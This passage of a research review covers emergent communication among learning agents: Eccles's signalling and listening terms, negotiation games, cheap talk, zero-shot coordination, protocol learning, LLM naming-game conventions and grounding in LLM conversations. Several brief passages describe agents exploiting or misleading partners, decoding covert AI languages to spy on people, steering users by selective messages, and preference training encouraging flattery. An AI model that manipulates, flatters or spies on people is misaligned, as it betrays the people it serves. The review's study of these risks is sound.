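A developer who studied only what these agents sent would have concluded that they were being open with each other. Researchers still use both measures. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, three cooperating agents, one of them blind, search a grid for prey. When a teammate finds the prey and broadcasts a message, the blind agent turns round on the next step and heads towards the prey.

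### Two additions to the objective

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned these measures into training objectives. They first explained why agents get stuck in babbling, where neither side gains by changing first. Even a slightly informative speaker may not break the deadlock, because if one action is clearly best without any information, a faint hint should not change the listener's choice. Developers also commonly reward agents for some randomness so that they keep exploring, which pushes the speaker back towards noise.

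Eccles and colleagues therefore added a term for each agent to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The speaker's term is

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda H(m) + \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

Here x is everything the speaker has observed and done so far, H(m) is the uncertainty about its message across all situations, and H(m | x) is the uncertainty left once x is known. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. To make the loss small, a speaker must use all its symbols about equally often overall but choose fairly predictably in any given situation. A dock worker who always whistles has an H(m) of zero. One who whistles or claps at random has a high H(m), but her H(m | x) is just as high, because knowing which crate holds the glass does not help predict her next sound.

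Eccles and colleagues found that maximising the mutual information H(m) − H(m | x) directly worked poorly. To switch from whistling to clapping for the left crate, a gradual learner must pass through a stage where it does each half the time, and an objective that penalises all unpredictability prevents this. They therefore set a target for H(m | x), typically about half of the maximum possible uncertainty. With 20 symbols, the target is about 2.2 bits, which is as unpredictable as choosing evenly among four or five symbols. At that setting, the loss gives the speaker a rough code to start from, which the task reward then has to make more precise.

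The listener's term compares what it does with what it would do if the messages were missing:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\,p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x')\,\big|$$

Here x now includes the messages the listener has received, x′ is the same history with those messages removed, and p(a | ·) is the probability of taking action a. The listener cannot observe what it would have done without the messages, so it learns a second prediction of its own behaviour, with the messages replaced by blanks.

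Suppose the listener must add a digit it can see to one that only the speaker can see. It sees a 3, so the sum is somewhere from 3 to 12, and without a message it gives each of the ten answers a probability of 0.1. If a message makes the listener certain that the answer is 7, that answer's probability rises by 0.9, the other nine each fall by 0.1, and the loss term comes to −1.8. If the listener ignores the message, the term is 0. But the term is also −1.8 if the message makes the listener certain of a wrong answer, so it rewards the listener for changing its prediction whether or not the new prediction is more accurate.

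A listener gets no more reward for considering a message and rightly setting it aside than for never receiving it. We would want more from the robot, which should consider what the worker says even when the glass has to come off first.

Each term makes learning easier for the other agent, so neither has to wait for the other to communicate sensibly before it can learn. Once the speaker's symbols vary with the situation, a listener gets more reward by attending to them, so it can learn to do so. Once the listener reacts to symbols, the speaker's choice of symbol affects the reward, so the speaker can learn which ones work.

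### Adding digits and finding treasure

Eccles and colleagues used two tasks, the first of which was a digit sum. The speaker sees an image of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and guesses the sum of the two, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the guess is right. A listener that receives no useful message is right one time in ten. The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents under each condition and counted communication as useful if the average reward was above 0.2 at the end of training.

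The second task, Treasure Hunt, takes place in a small maze. Four tunnels lead down from an upper corridor, and a treasure lies at the bottom of one of them. An agent in the lower corridor can spot the treasure quickly but can never reach it. Its partner in the upper corridor can reach the treasure but has to search tunnel by tunnel. At every step, each agent can send its partner one of five symbols, and both earn 1 whenever the upper agent collects a treasure. A pair counted as successful if it earned more than 13, the most that any of 50 pairs earned without a communication channel.

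| Added to the objective | Useful communication, digit sums | Useful communication, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Listening term | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling term | 98% | 84% |
| Both terms | 100% | 94% |

The order in which the agents improved supports the explanation. Eccles and colleagues repeatedly calculated how much each agent could gain by using the channel as well as possible, given its partner's current behaviour. The speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's with the listening term, and after it with the signalling term. Signalling may have helped more than listening because most of the many ways to react to a message make the listener's choices worse, especially before the speaker has a sensible code.

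The terms get agents to start communicating, but the communication remains imperfect. In the pair with the median score in Treasure Hunt, the agent in the lower corridor stayed near the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. Its partner had to search the other three tunnels without help. The partner did listen, though. When the researchers overrode the channel with the symbol for one tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps instead of 101.

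The same test shows how vulnerable such an agent would be to anyone with other aims who gained control of the channel. In both tasks the two agents shared a single reward, so neither could profit from misleading the other. Eccles and colleagues warn that where interests partly conflict, signalling and listening can each make an agent easier to exploit. They suggest that this may be less serious than it looks, because the terms mainly serve to get agents to start using the channel. That is reassuring if developers remove the terms once a protocol exists, but a drive that is part of an agent's lasting motivation would remain, and the agent would still find it worthwhile to be swayed.

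The more recent *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, 2025) uses a game based on Among Us, in which the players must work out through discussion which of them is an impostor. The models learn to listen by predicting facts about the game from what the others say, and they learn to speak by being rewarded for influencing the others. Predicting facts is a better target for the listener than Eccles's listening term, which would reward a listener for changing its behaviour in response to a lie. Sarkar's training discourages listeners from believing lies, because doing so makes their predictions worse. However, Sarkar's method needs a training environment in which the developers know the facts.

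### Negotiators with separate and shared rewards

Eccles and colleagues varied the drive to communicate and held the shared reward fixed. A year earlier, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had done something close to the reverse in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. In its game, two agents divide a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

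In one version of the experiment the agents were selfish, each earning the value of its own share, and in another they were prosocial, each earning the total of both shares. Some pairs could communicate only through cheap talk, strings of symbols that had no prior meaning and committed neither agent to anything. These agents could not see each other's proposals, so they had only the symbols to go by when deciding whether to accept one. Other pairs could see the proposals but not send symbols, could do both, or could do neither.

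A pair's score is the joint value it achieved, as a fraction of the largest possible. Selfish agents scored 0.75 with the symbols and 0.77 with no channel, but the difference means little because scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The selfish agents' messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Prosocial agents scored 0.99 with the symbols and 0.95 without them, and the symbols also made their scores vary much less.

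To find out what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from them. It predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time for prosocial pairs, compared with 25% for selfish pairs and 20% by chance. The prosocial agents also took on different roles. The first agent's messages revealed almost nothing about its values, so the second agent shared its values and the first worked out the best division.

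The gain from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small because prosocial agents need little information to do well. For instance, one of them can take everything it values at all. In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) studied a similar game in which the agents always share their reward, and estimated that silent agents could reach about 0.92. The agents sent numbers instead of symbols, and Villanger and Bojesen adapted the signalling term to penalise messages that were too close together. This raised the score from 0.951 to 0.986, so encouraging the agents to signal helped even though their shared reward already gave them a reason to.

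Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. The experiment does favour Tomasello over Viteri on whether cooperation or communication comes first. When the researchers changed the agents' objectives, meaningful messages followed. When they gave selfish agents a channel without changing their objectives, neither meaningful messages nor better deals appeared. But those selfish agents had only an opportunity to communicate, with no drive to do so. Adding Eccles's terms to the objectives of selfish negotiators would test the proposal most directly, but neither team tried this. Such agents might reveal their values and reach better deals, or a partner might use what they revealed to work out the worst offer they would accept.

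The selfish agents could bargain when their messages were binding. When they could see each other's proposals, they asked for too much at first and then compromised, and each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. When they could exchange both proposals and non-binding messages, they scored 0.87. They were able to communicate, but had no reason to attach meaning to messages that weren't binding.

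Cao and colleagues suspect that their result depends partly on the games not being repeated. The agents had no memory of earlier games, so an agent whose proposals did not match its words faced no consequences. If the same two agents met again and remembered, each could punish the other for misleading it, and talk might become more reliable. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) gives some evidence that the setting matters. In its simulations, self-interested agents in a network sustain cooperation by cheap talk, even when they sometimes try strategies at random. But the simulations use an evolutionary model, so they do not show that individual learners would learn to do the same.

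Cao and colleagues also placed one agent in a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial, and tested it against the prosocial ones. When the community had one prosocial member and the agents could see proposals, a selfish agent that went first took 81% of the value available to it from that member. Adding name tags, which let the agent recognise its partner, raised the figure to 96%. With five prosocial members and name tags, it took essentially all of the available value. Learning about its partners made the selfish agent better at exploiting the prosocial ones, much as Krebs and Dawkins would expect.

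### When interests partly conflict

Crawford and Sobel's model rules out communication only when interests diverge enough, although Cao and colleagues say that theory predicts none once interests diverge by a finite amount. The surveyor with a brother in roofing, for example, could still say "light" and "heavy" truthfully. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning agents achieve this kind of partial honesty. The sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle. The sender sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each does better the closer the point is to its own target. The angle between the targets sets the degree of conflict, from 0° when their interests are identical to 180° when they are opposed.

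Ordinary learning algorithms produced communication between agents with partly conflicting interests, and the agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Simple geometry suggests why conflict should discourage a sender from communicating. A receiver with no information misses the sender's target by 90° on average, while a fully informed receiver that pursues only its own target misses by the angle between the two targets. When that angle exceeds 90°, a sender facing such a receiver would do better if its messages carried no information.

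Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. If a message draws the receiver away from its own target, the sender is signalling and the receiver is listening, so Lowe's measures of signalling and listening can both be high while one side loses. Anyone measuring communication between competitors therefore also has to check who benefits.

They also returned to the negotiation game in which Cao's selfish agents had failed to communicate. They found that communication emerges there only if both agents benefit from it, and that selfish agents did learn to communicate after a slight change to the game. Agents therefore do not need a shared reward to communicate as long as both benefit from it, and a small change to the rules can determine whether both benefit.

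These experiments are consistent with cheap-talk theory, which predicts that messages carry less information as interests diverge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which sets out correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning, points out that game-theoretic results on communication settle questions that practitioners otherwise answer by experiment. If the interests of an AI system and its users diverge enough, a better communication protocol will not make their messages informative, and the developer has to change the system's rewards or the rules under which the two interact.

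### A robot that finds conversation interesting

The agents in these experiments communicate because it earns them a reward or because their objective includes a term that encourages it. Byrnes's chess program, which grows up in a loving home and learns nothing about people, raises the question of whether an agent could come to want conversation without such a reward or term. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) tried this in *Discovering communication* with a robot that they made curious but gave no drive to communicate.

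The robot, a Sony AIBO dog, constantly predicts what its sensors will register next. Its reward is its learning progress, meaning how much its average prediction error ē has recently fallen:

$$L(t) = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

where τ is typically 15 actions. The robot keeps a separate record for each kind of situation and usually chooses the action that promises the most progress. Things that it already predicts perfectly bore it, and so do things that it can't learn to predict.

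Oudeyer and Kaplan put the robot on a play mat with a cloth elephant ear that it could bite, a hanging toy that it could hit, and a second, "adult" robot. The adult was programmed to imitate, in a lower voice, any sound the young robot made while facing it. The young robot was not programmed to treat the adult as special, or even to treat its own voice differently from its legs. At first it moved at random. It then practised one ability at a time, often on the wrong object, for example by barking at the elephant ear. Next it learned to bite the ear and hit the toy. Finally it concentrated on vocalising towards the adult and listening to the replies. Most runs, each lasting about half a day, followed this order. *Self-Organization of Early Vocal Development in Infants and Machines*, by Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer, later developed the idea in a computational model where curiosity organises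 the stages of early vocal learning.

Oudeyer and Kaplan call the result a primitive form of vocal interaction, not linguistic communication. The sounds had no meaning, and the adult did not learn anything. The researchers had also arranged the environment so that talking to the adult was harder to master than biting and hitting, but still learnable. The experiment nevertheless answers part of Byrnes's challenge. The chess program fails because its only objective is chess, but a more general motive can lead an agent to seek out a responsive partner, provided that the agent can perceive the partner's responses and make progress in predicting them.

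However, curiosity about a partner fades. As the young robot gets better at predicting the adult's replies, it makes less progress and so earns less reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan expect children to stay interested because there is always more language for them to master, but a dock worker may have only a handful of gestures to learn. A robot motivated only by curiosity would study her signals until it could predict them and then turn to something else, perhaps just when it had learned which crate held the glass. It might also find that it could learn as much about her by dropping the crate as by leaving it alone.

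## Learning a protocol that others already use

So far, the agents in these experiments have built their codes together with the partners they then used them with. A robot that arrives at a working dock instead has to learn the workers' signals, because they have used them for years and will not develop new ones for the robot.

### Why a code fails with outsiders

Any pairing of sounds with crates works as long as everyone uses the same one. With eight crates and eight sounds there are 8! = 40,320 pairings, so two crews that train separately will almost certainly end up with different ones. If a robot from one crew joins the other, it has on average a 1/8 chance of going to the right crate when it hears a sound, the same as if it ignored the sound and picked a crate at random.

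Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, put this formally. Speakers A and B use equivalent codes if some one-to-one relabelling φ turns B's message into A's in every situation o:

$$\pi_A(o) = \phi\big(\pi_B(o)\big)$$

Codes can also differ in ways that relabelling the messages cannot fix. For example, a speaker guiding someone across a grid of 25 squares might name the direction of travel, which requires four different messages, or the destination, which requires 25.

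### Meeting strangers with no data

In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately must succeed the first time they meet, with no record of how the other behaves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. They can only choose at random, which earns 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, both strangers should pull it, because it is the only one they can both single out. Choosing at random among the other nine would earn about 0.11 on average.

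Agents that train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, miss this solution. They settle on one of the levers that pay 1, score perfectly in training, and fail with agents from other training runs. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, shuffles the partner's labels during training and looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\big]$$

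Here J is the pair's expected reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Arbitrary habits bring little reward under relabelling, so the agent learns to rely on features that relabelling doesn't change, such as the one payoff that differs from the rest. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players cannot see their own cards, other-play agents paired with independently trained partners scored higher than self-play agents did. Preliminary results with human partners also favoured other-play.

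This helps less with communication, because symbols that take no effort to send and have no prior meaning are as interchangeable as ten identical levers. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found a solution for signals that take different amounts of effort. A robot that signals by moving its limbs spends more energy on some gestures than on others, and some meanings come up more often than others. Two strangers can then both work out that the gesture that takes the least energy should carry the most common meaning.

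In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that other-play can have several mutually incompatible best solutions and does not choose among them consistently. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the rule solves the formal problem. They then concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one, since zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

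Zero-shot coordination also assumes that the partner has prepared to meet strangers. Dock workers have not, but a newcomer could learn their code by watching them.

### Joining a community after watching it

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, call this task the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem. The learner, or "joiner", gets a set of records from a community that already communicates well. Each record contains what the speaker observed, the message it sent, what the listener observed, and what the listener then did. The joiner must replace one member of the community and earn the team as much reward as possible. It cannot practise with the community beforehand, because a beginner's mistakes might disrupt the work, so it has to perform well the first time it joins.

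Cope and McBurney compare two methods. The simpler one is imitation. One network learns to predict the speaker's message from what the speaker saw, and another learns to predict the listener's action from what the listener saw and heard.

The other method is translation. The joiner first practises the task with simulated partners until they develop a code of their own. It then learns to convert between that code and the community's. Suppose that in practice the robot's code came to use three beeps for "the glass is on the left". In one of the records, a worker sees the glass on the left and whistles. The robot's own network would have sent three beeps in her place, so the record becomes an example of a whistle that translates as three beeps. With enough examples, the robot learns one translator for speaking, τˢ, and one for listening, τʳ. When it joins the crew, it sends messages and acts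 as follows:

$$m_{\text{out}} = \tau^s\big(o, \pi^c(o)\big), \qquad a = \pi^e\big(o, \tau^r(o, m_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Here o is what the robot observes, πᶜ(o) is the message it would send in its own code, and πᵉ is the policy for acting that it learned in practice. So the robot hears a whistle, converts it to three beeps, and does what it has always done on hearing three beeps.

The first test used a five-by-five grid. Each of three agents had to reach a goal it could not see from a distance, while a teammate knew roughly where the goal was. With records from 100 episodes, both methods did as well as the original team. Cope and McBurney then kept only the records in which the agent to be replaced was in the first two columns of the grid. The translator did as well as before, but the imitator did much worse.

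The second test was a driving game in which two drivers each knew the other's destination. Translation did better with few records, but imitation overtook it as the number of records grew. Imitation lost this advantage when the researchers put a pit in the middle of the map and penalised drivers for entering it. The translator's performance barely dropped, while the imitator's fell sharply, even with 1,000 episodes of data, the amount at which it had done better without the pit.

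Cope and McBurney explain that skilled drivers avoid the pit, so their records contain few examples of getting out of it. An imitator that drifts off course reaches situations it has never seen and makes more mistakes there, which take it further off course. The translator has already learned to drive, so it needs the records only to learn the code.

The researchers also tested the methods on human data. A person steered both cars at once for 70 episodes, which the researchers doubled to 140 by swapping the drivers' roles. The episodes contained no messages, so the researchers created some by treating each driver's action as an instruction from the other, such as "Turn Clockwise". The user then drove one car towards an unknown destination while receiving instructions from a translator, an imitator or a random source, without knowing which. Only the translator's instructions helped, as the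 imitator's were no better than random ones.

This is a small result. The researchers seem to have played the game themselves, the messages were simple commands that humans didn't have to learn, and the test covered only the joiner's ability to speak. Still, it suggests that practice at a task can make up for a shortage of examples of the code. But the translator has to practise in a simulation of the task that includes the reward, so it is given the team's goal before it learns any of the team's language.

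### Decoding from the outside

The joiner's records also include what the speaker privately saw, which an onlooker usually cannot know. Cope and McBurney (2025) drop this assumption. Their observer knows the rules of the task but sees only messages and actions, and it infers the rest by assuming that the speaker and listener both act sensibly.

Suppose a speaker sends "0011", and the listener, somewhere on a four-by-four grid, moves right, right and up. A sensible listener would not walk into a wall or away from its goal, so it must have started in the two left-hand columns, below the top row, and its goal must lie in the two right-hand columns, above the bottom row. That leaves six of the sixteen squares as possible goals. Each further use of "0011" rules out more squares, until an observer can tell which square it refers to.

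Cope and McBurney trained a network to make such inferences on a grid of 25 squares, each with its own message. It identified 12 goals exactly, another 12 to within one step, and the last to within two. Even the errors show that it had learned which messages have similar meanings. However, the conditions were favourable because each episode used a single message and the observed agents followed the policy that the network assumed.

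### Language models with a regular partner

Language models already know public languages, but people also make small private codes within a language. A worker who first says "the crate with the cracked slat and the red sticker" will soon say just "red sticker" to a colleague who has heard the longer description.

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether models do this too. In each game, a speaker describes one of four similar pictures and a listener picks it out. Each picture comes up six times, for 24 turns in all. Human speakers use fewer words each time and keep reusing the same ones. None of the five models did so unprompted. The two open models mostly repeated themselves. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept adding new words. These three behaved more like people only after detailed instructions to shorten each message,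 reuse words from the previous one, and stop changing it once it could get no shorter.

The models were better at following a partner's shorthand than at developing their own. When GPT-4 saw each human description without the earlier turns, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the descriptions got shorter. When it had the earlier turns and the pictures kept their labels, it reached 100%, though it may have done this partly by matching words to labels without looking at the pictures. Hua and Artzi suggest that the models don't shorten their own messages because producing words takes them no effort.

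Two later projects trained models to adapt. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from 2,000 television scripts of characters mentioning something again in fewer words, and trained models to prefer the shorter mention. In a word game that the models had not trained on, Gemma's average message shrank from 42.1 characters to 31.0 over six rounds, and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. People's average fell to 17.3 characters, but that figure leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions.

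Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions without human examples of shortening. The model produced four descriptions of a picture, a listener model tried to identify the picture from each one, and training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In games with people, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by 16%. For abstract shapes, the figures were 29% and 27%. A model trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game, while training only for brevity left a simulated listener guessing at close to chance.

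The last two results matter for designing a communicative drive because an agent that values only being understood has no reason to develop a shorthand, and one that values only brevity stops making sense. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may adapt without special training.

### How populations settle on a name

Researchers use the naming game to study how a code spreads among people who mostly meet in pairs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the simplest version. A random speaker says a word from its list to a random hearer, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list contains that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. After enough rounds, everyone has the same word.

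In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of the game. They paired 24 copies of a model at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Three of the four models agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement.

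In a version with only the letters Q and M, an individual copy of Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. It began with no measurable preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it reacted differently to the two letters when its memories were mixed. The population therefore leaned towards M, which nobody could have predicted from a single copy's first choice.

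Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate a threshold for seven of twelve newer and older models, and none of the seven fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. In one run, six agents that never switched letters, in a group of 24, replaced the convention completely within 162 interactions. When agents learn readily from their partners, a minority that never adapts can also easily change what they have learned.

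Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models formed a convention spontaneously. They showed the game's instructions to a range of models. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the same move as the best response to a match. The models that played the game might therefore have been reproducing their training data.

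*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that models asked whether they faced one player or a whole population answered one player every time. If each copy had always kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The models' answers are good evidence against the charge that the models were reproducing an outcome they already knew, but do not show that the models worked out for themselves the value of repeating a letter that had matched.

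The models also had a reason to match, because the instructions offered points for it and told each player to maximise its own score. The reward may not always be necessary. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached consensus without any incentive, though only in groups of limited size, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a size limit that varies from model to model. Reaching consensus without an incentive looks like a tendency to conform, which would help a newcomer pick up a crew's code whether or not it cared about the crew.

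### From sharing a code to cooperating

Learning a protocol does not by itself make an agent cooperative. The observer that decoded messages on the grid never joined the team, and it would have learned just as much if it had planned to steal from them. Cope and McBurney suggest using such methods to decode covert languages between AI systems. A safety team could use them to check on its own agents, but an agent could equally use them to spy on people.

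The objective used to train an agent to speak an existing protocol also suits a fraudster, who has to speak it too. In *Joining the Conversation*, Cope and McBurney (2022) imagine someone writing a note to guide a shopper round a supermarket. The learner has to find the message that makes the shopper most likely to follow the intended route. A writer who wants to steer the shopper past the most expensive shelves needs the same skill. Cope and McBurney set this possibility aside in a footnote by assuming that everyone is sincere. Vaduguru and colleagues similarly warn that a model may recommend a product in very few words by leaving out important facts about it.

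In the joining experiments, cooperation comes from the reward. Cope and McBurney define a good joiner as one that maximises the team's reward, and the translator trains with that reward before it sees any records. The translators learn only to match messages with messages, so they would work just as well if a developer attached them to a policy with a different aim.

The best reply is that a shared code makes cooperation cheaper for agents that are already inclined to it. Cope and McBurney give the example of someone injured on a London street, where passers-by can organise help at once because they all speak English. Suppose that sparing the glass is worth V to the dock worker, that attending to her signal costs the robot c, and that the robot understands her with probability p. If it gives her interests a weight w compared with its own, it will make the effort when

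$$w\,p\,V > c$$

Let V be 100 and c be 5. A robot that doesn't know the code and has to guess among eight crates will stop to help only if w is above 0.4, while one that knows the code will stop whenever w is above 0.05. Learning the protocol therefore allows a robot with only weak concern for others to give useful help. If w is zero, the robot won't stop however well it knows the code, unless it gains something itself.

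This calculation leaves out the effort of learning the code, which the robot has to make before it knows how often the code will be useful. A mildly helpful robot that weighed each signal separately might never find that effort worthwhile. A drive to learn other agents' codes would lead it to learn the code anyway, but would have the same effect on a robot that intended to steal the glass.

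## Checking that one has been understood

A shared code does not guarantee understanding. The robot may know that a raised hand means "not this one" and still be looking at the wrong crate. People guard against such mistakes by asking, confirming and correcting, a process psychologists call grounding.

### Presenting and accepting

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something to the other, who accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

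Their first example comes from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara, stumbling a little, whether she and her husband have a car. This question is the presentation. Barbara replies "have a car?", so Alan can tell that she followed the start of his question but is unsure about the end. He confirms with "yeah", and Barbara says "no", meaning they have no car. Her "no" answers the question and also completes the acceptance, since she could hardly have answered sensibly without understanding it.

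A reply can also expose a misunderstanding. When Groucho Marx says that he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him. Groucho now knows that the introduction has failed and can correct the misunderstanding directly.

A listener may fail to notice that someone spoke, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words but not grasp the meaning. Each failure needs a different remedy. If the robot keeps working after the dock worker's signal, she cannot tell whether to slap the crate harder, repeat the gesture or try a different one.

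People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod or an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or steady attention, rather than treating the absence of complaints as proof. If every acknowledgement had to be acknowledged in turn, the conversation could never progress. Clark and Brennan point out that a fitting reply avoids this problem because it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time.

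How much evidence people want that they have been understood depends on what they are doing. They aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes". A person taking down a book's identification number repeats "F six two" and waits for a "yes", because one wrong digit would make the number useless. In casual gossip, a nod is usually enough.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort. For example, a speaker who had to identify an abstract figure asked, "the person ice skating that has two arms?" Offering a rough description and letting the listener object took less time than planning a perfect one would have. Davies (2006) tested this idea by coding how much effort people put into their utterances in dialogues. The results favoured a different principle, that speakers minimise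 their own effort. If Davies is right, a person who types a vague request to an AI system is leaving the system to work out what they mean.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to "move Friday's meeting up an hour". The assistant thinks it 60% likely that she wants the meeting earlier and 40% likely that she wants it later. (Arriving at such probabilities is a matter of inferring what a speaker wants from what she says.) The right change is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting on the likelier reading is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the cost of the question in time and annoyance. Asking therefore pays when

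$$1 - c > 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad c < 0.4$$

More generally, if the most likely reading has probability p, asking is worthwhile when the burden of asking, c, is below 1 − p. If p is 0.95, c must be below 0.05.

The more harm a wrong guess would do, the more inconvenient a question can be and still be worth asking. If the wrong change makes the manager miss a client and does harm worth 2, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. Asking is then better than guessing even if the inconvenience of the question cancels out the full value of the right change.

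Mistakes that are easy to fix push the other way. Suppose that the manager notices a wrong change with probability d and can correct it at a cost of r. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 + 0.4d(1 − r), and asking pays when

$$c < 0.4\,\big[1 - d(1-r)\big]$$

If she always notices the mistake and correcting it carries a penalty of 0.2, the question is worth asking only if its own penalty is below 0.08. If she notices only half the time, that threshold rises to 0.24. Trying something and repairing it later, as the speaker did with the ice skater, works well only when the other person is likely to spot the mistake.

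### How often language models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in identical situations. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person offered emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. A second model, whose labels the researchers had checked against their own, then counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person has said.

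On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain a grounding act. The researchers tried several other models on the emotional support conversations, with these results:

| Share of messages | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions to use grounding acts | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
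| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

The instructions made GPT-3.5 ask one and a half times as many follow-up questions as the people did, but its clarifying questions still did not come where people asked theirs.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes grounding. Their experiment with Mistral, a small open model, supports this mainly for the timing of grounding acts. As training went on, the model's timing of each of the three acts matched people's less and less, but it acknowledged more often than before, and more often than people do. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the acts became rarer.

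The cause may lie in the preference data. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone who compares two single replies sees the drawback of a question but not the better answer it would have led to. Preference training can encourage flattery in a similar way, since people may choose the reply that pleases them at the time.

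### Who does the repairing

The simulations isolate the model's next message but cannot show what happens to real users. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies logs of people using OpenAI models through the services WildChat and Bing Chat, and compares them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

Users clarified in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%. Users also asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models. About 18% of users' messages repaired a misunderstanding, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person. In 10.7% of WildChat sessions, the user restarted something they had tried within the previous half hour.

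The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models. The amount of repair users had to do afterwards did differ, although some of this difference may reflect the tasks, which were not the same in the three collections. The models also dealt with doubt by giving more than the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Covering both readings of a request avoids a question but gives the user more to read.

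On WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% straight after another such message. Early failures may cause later ones, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused another.

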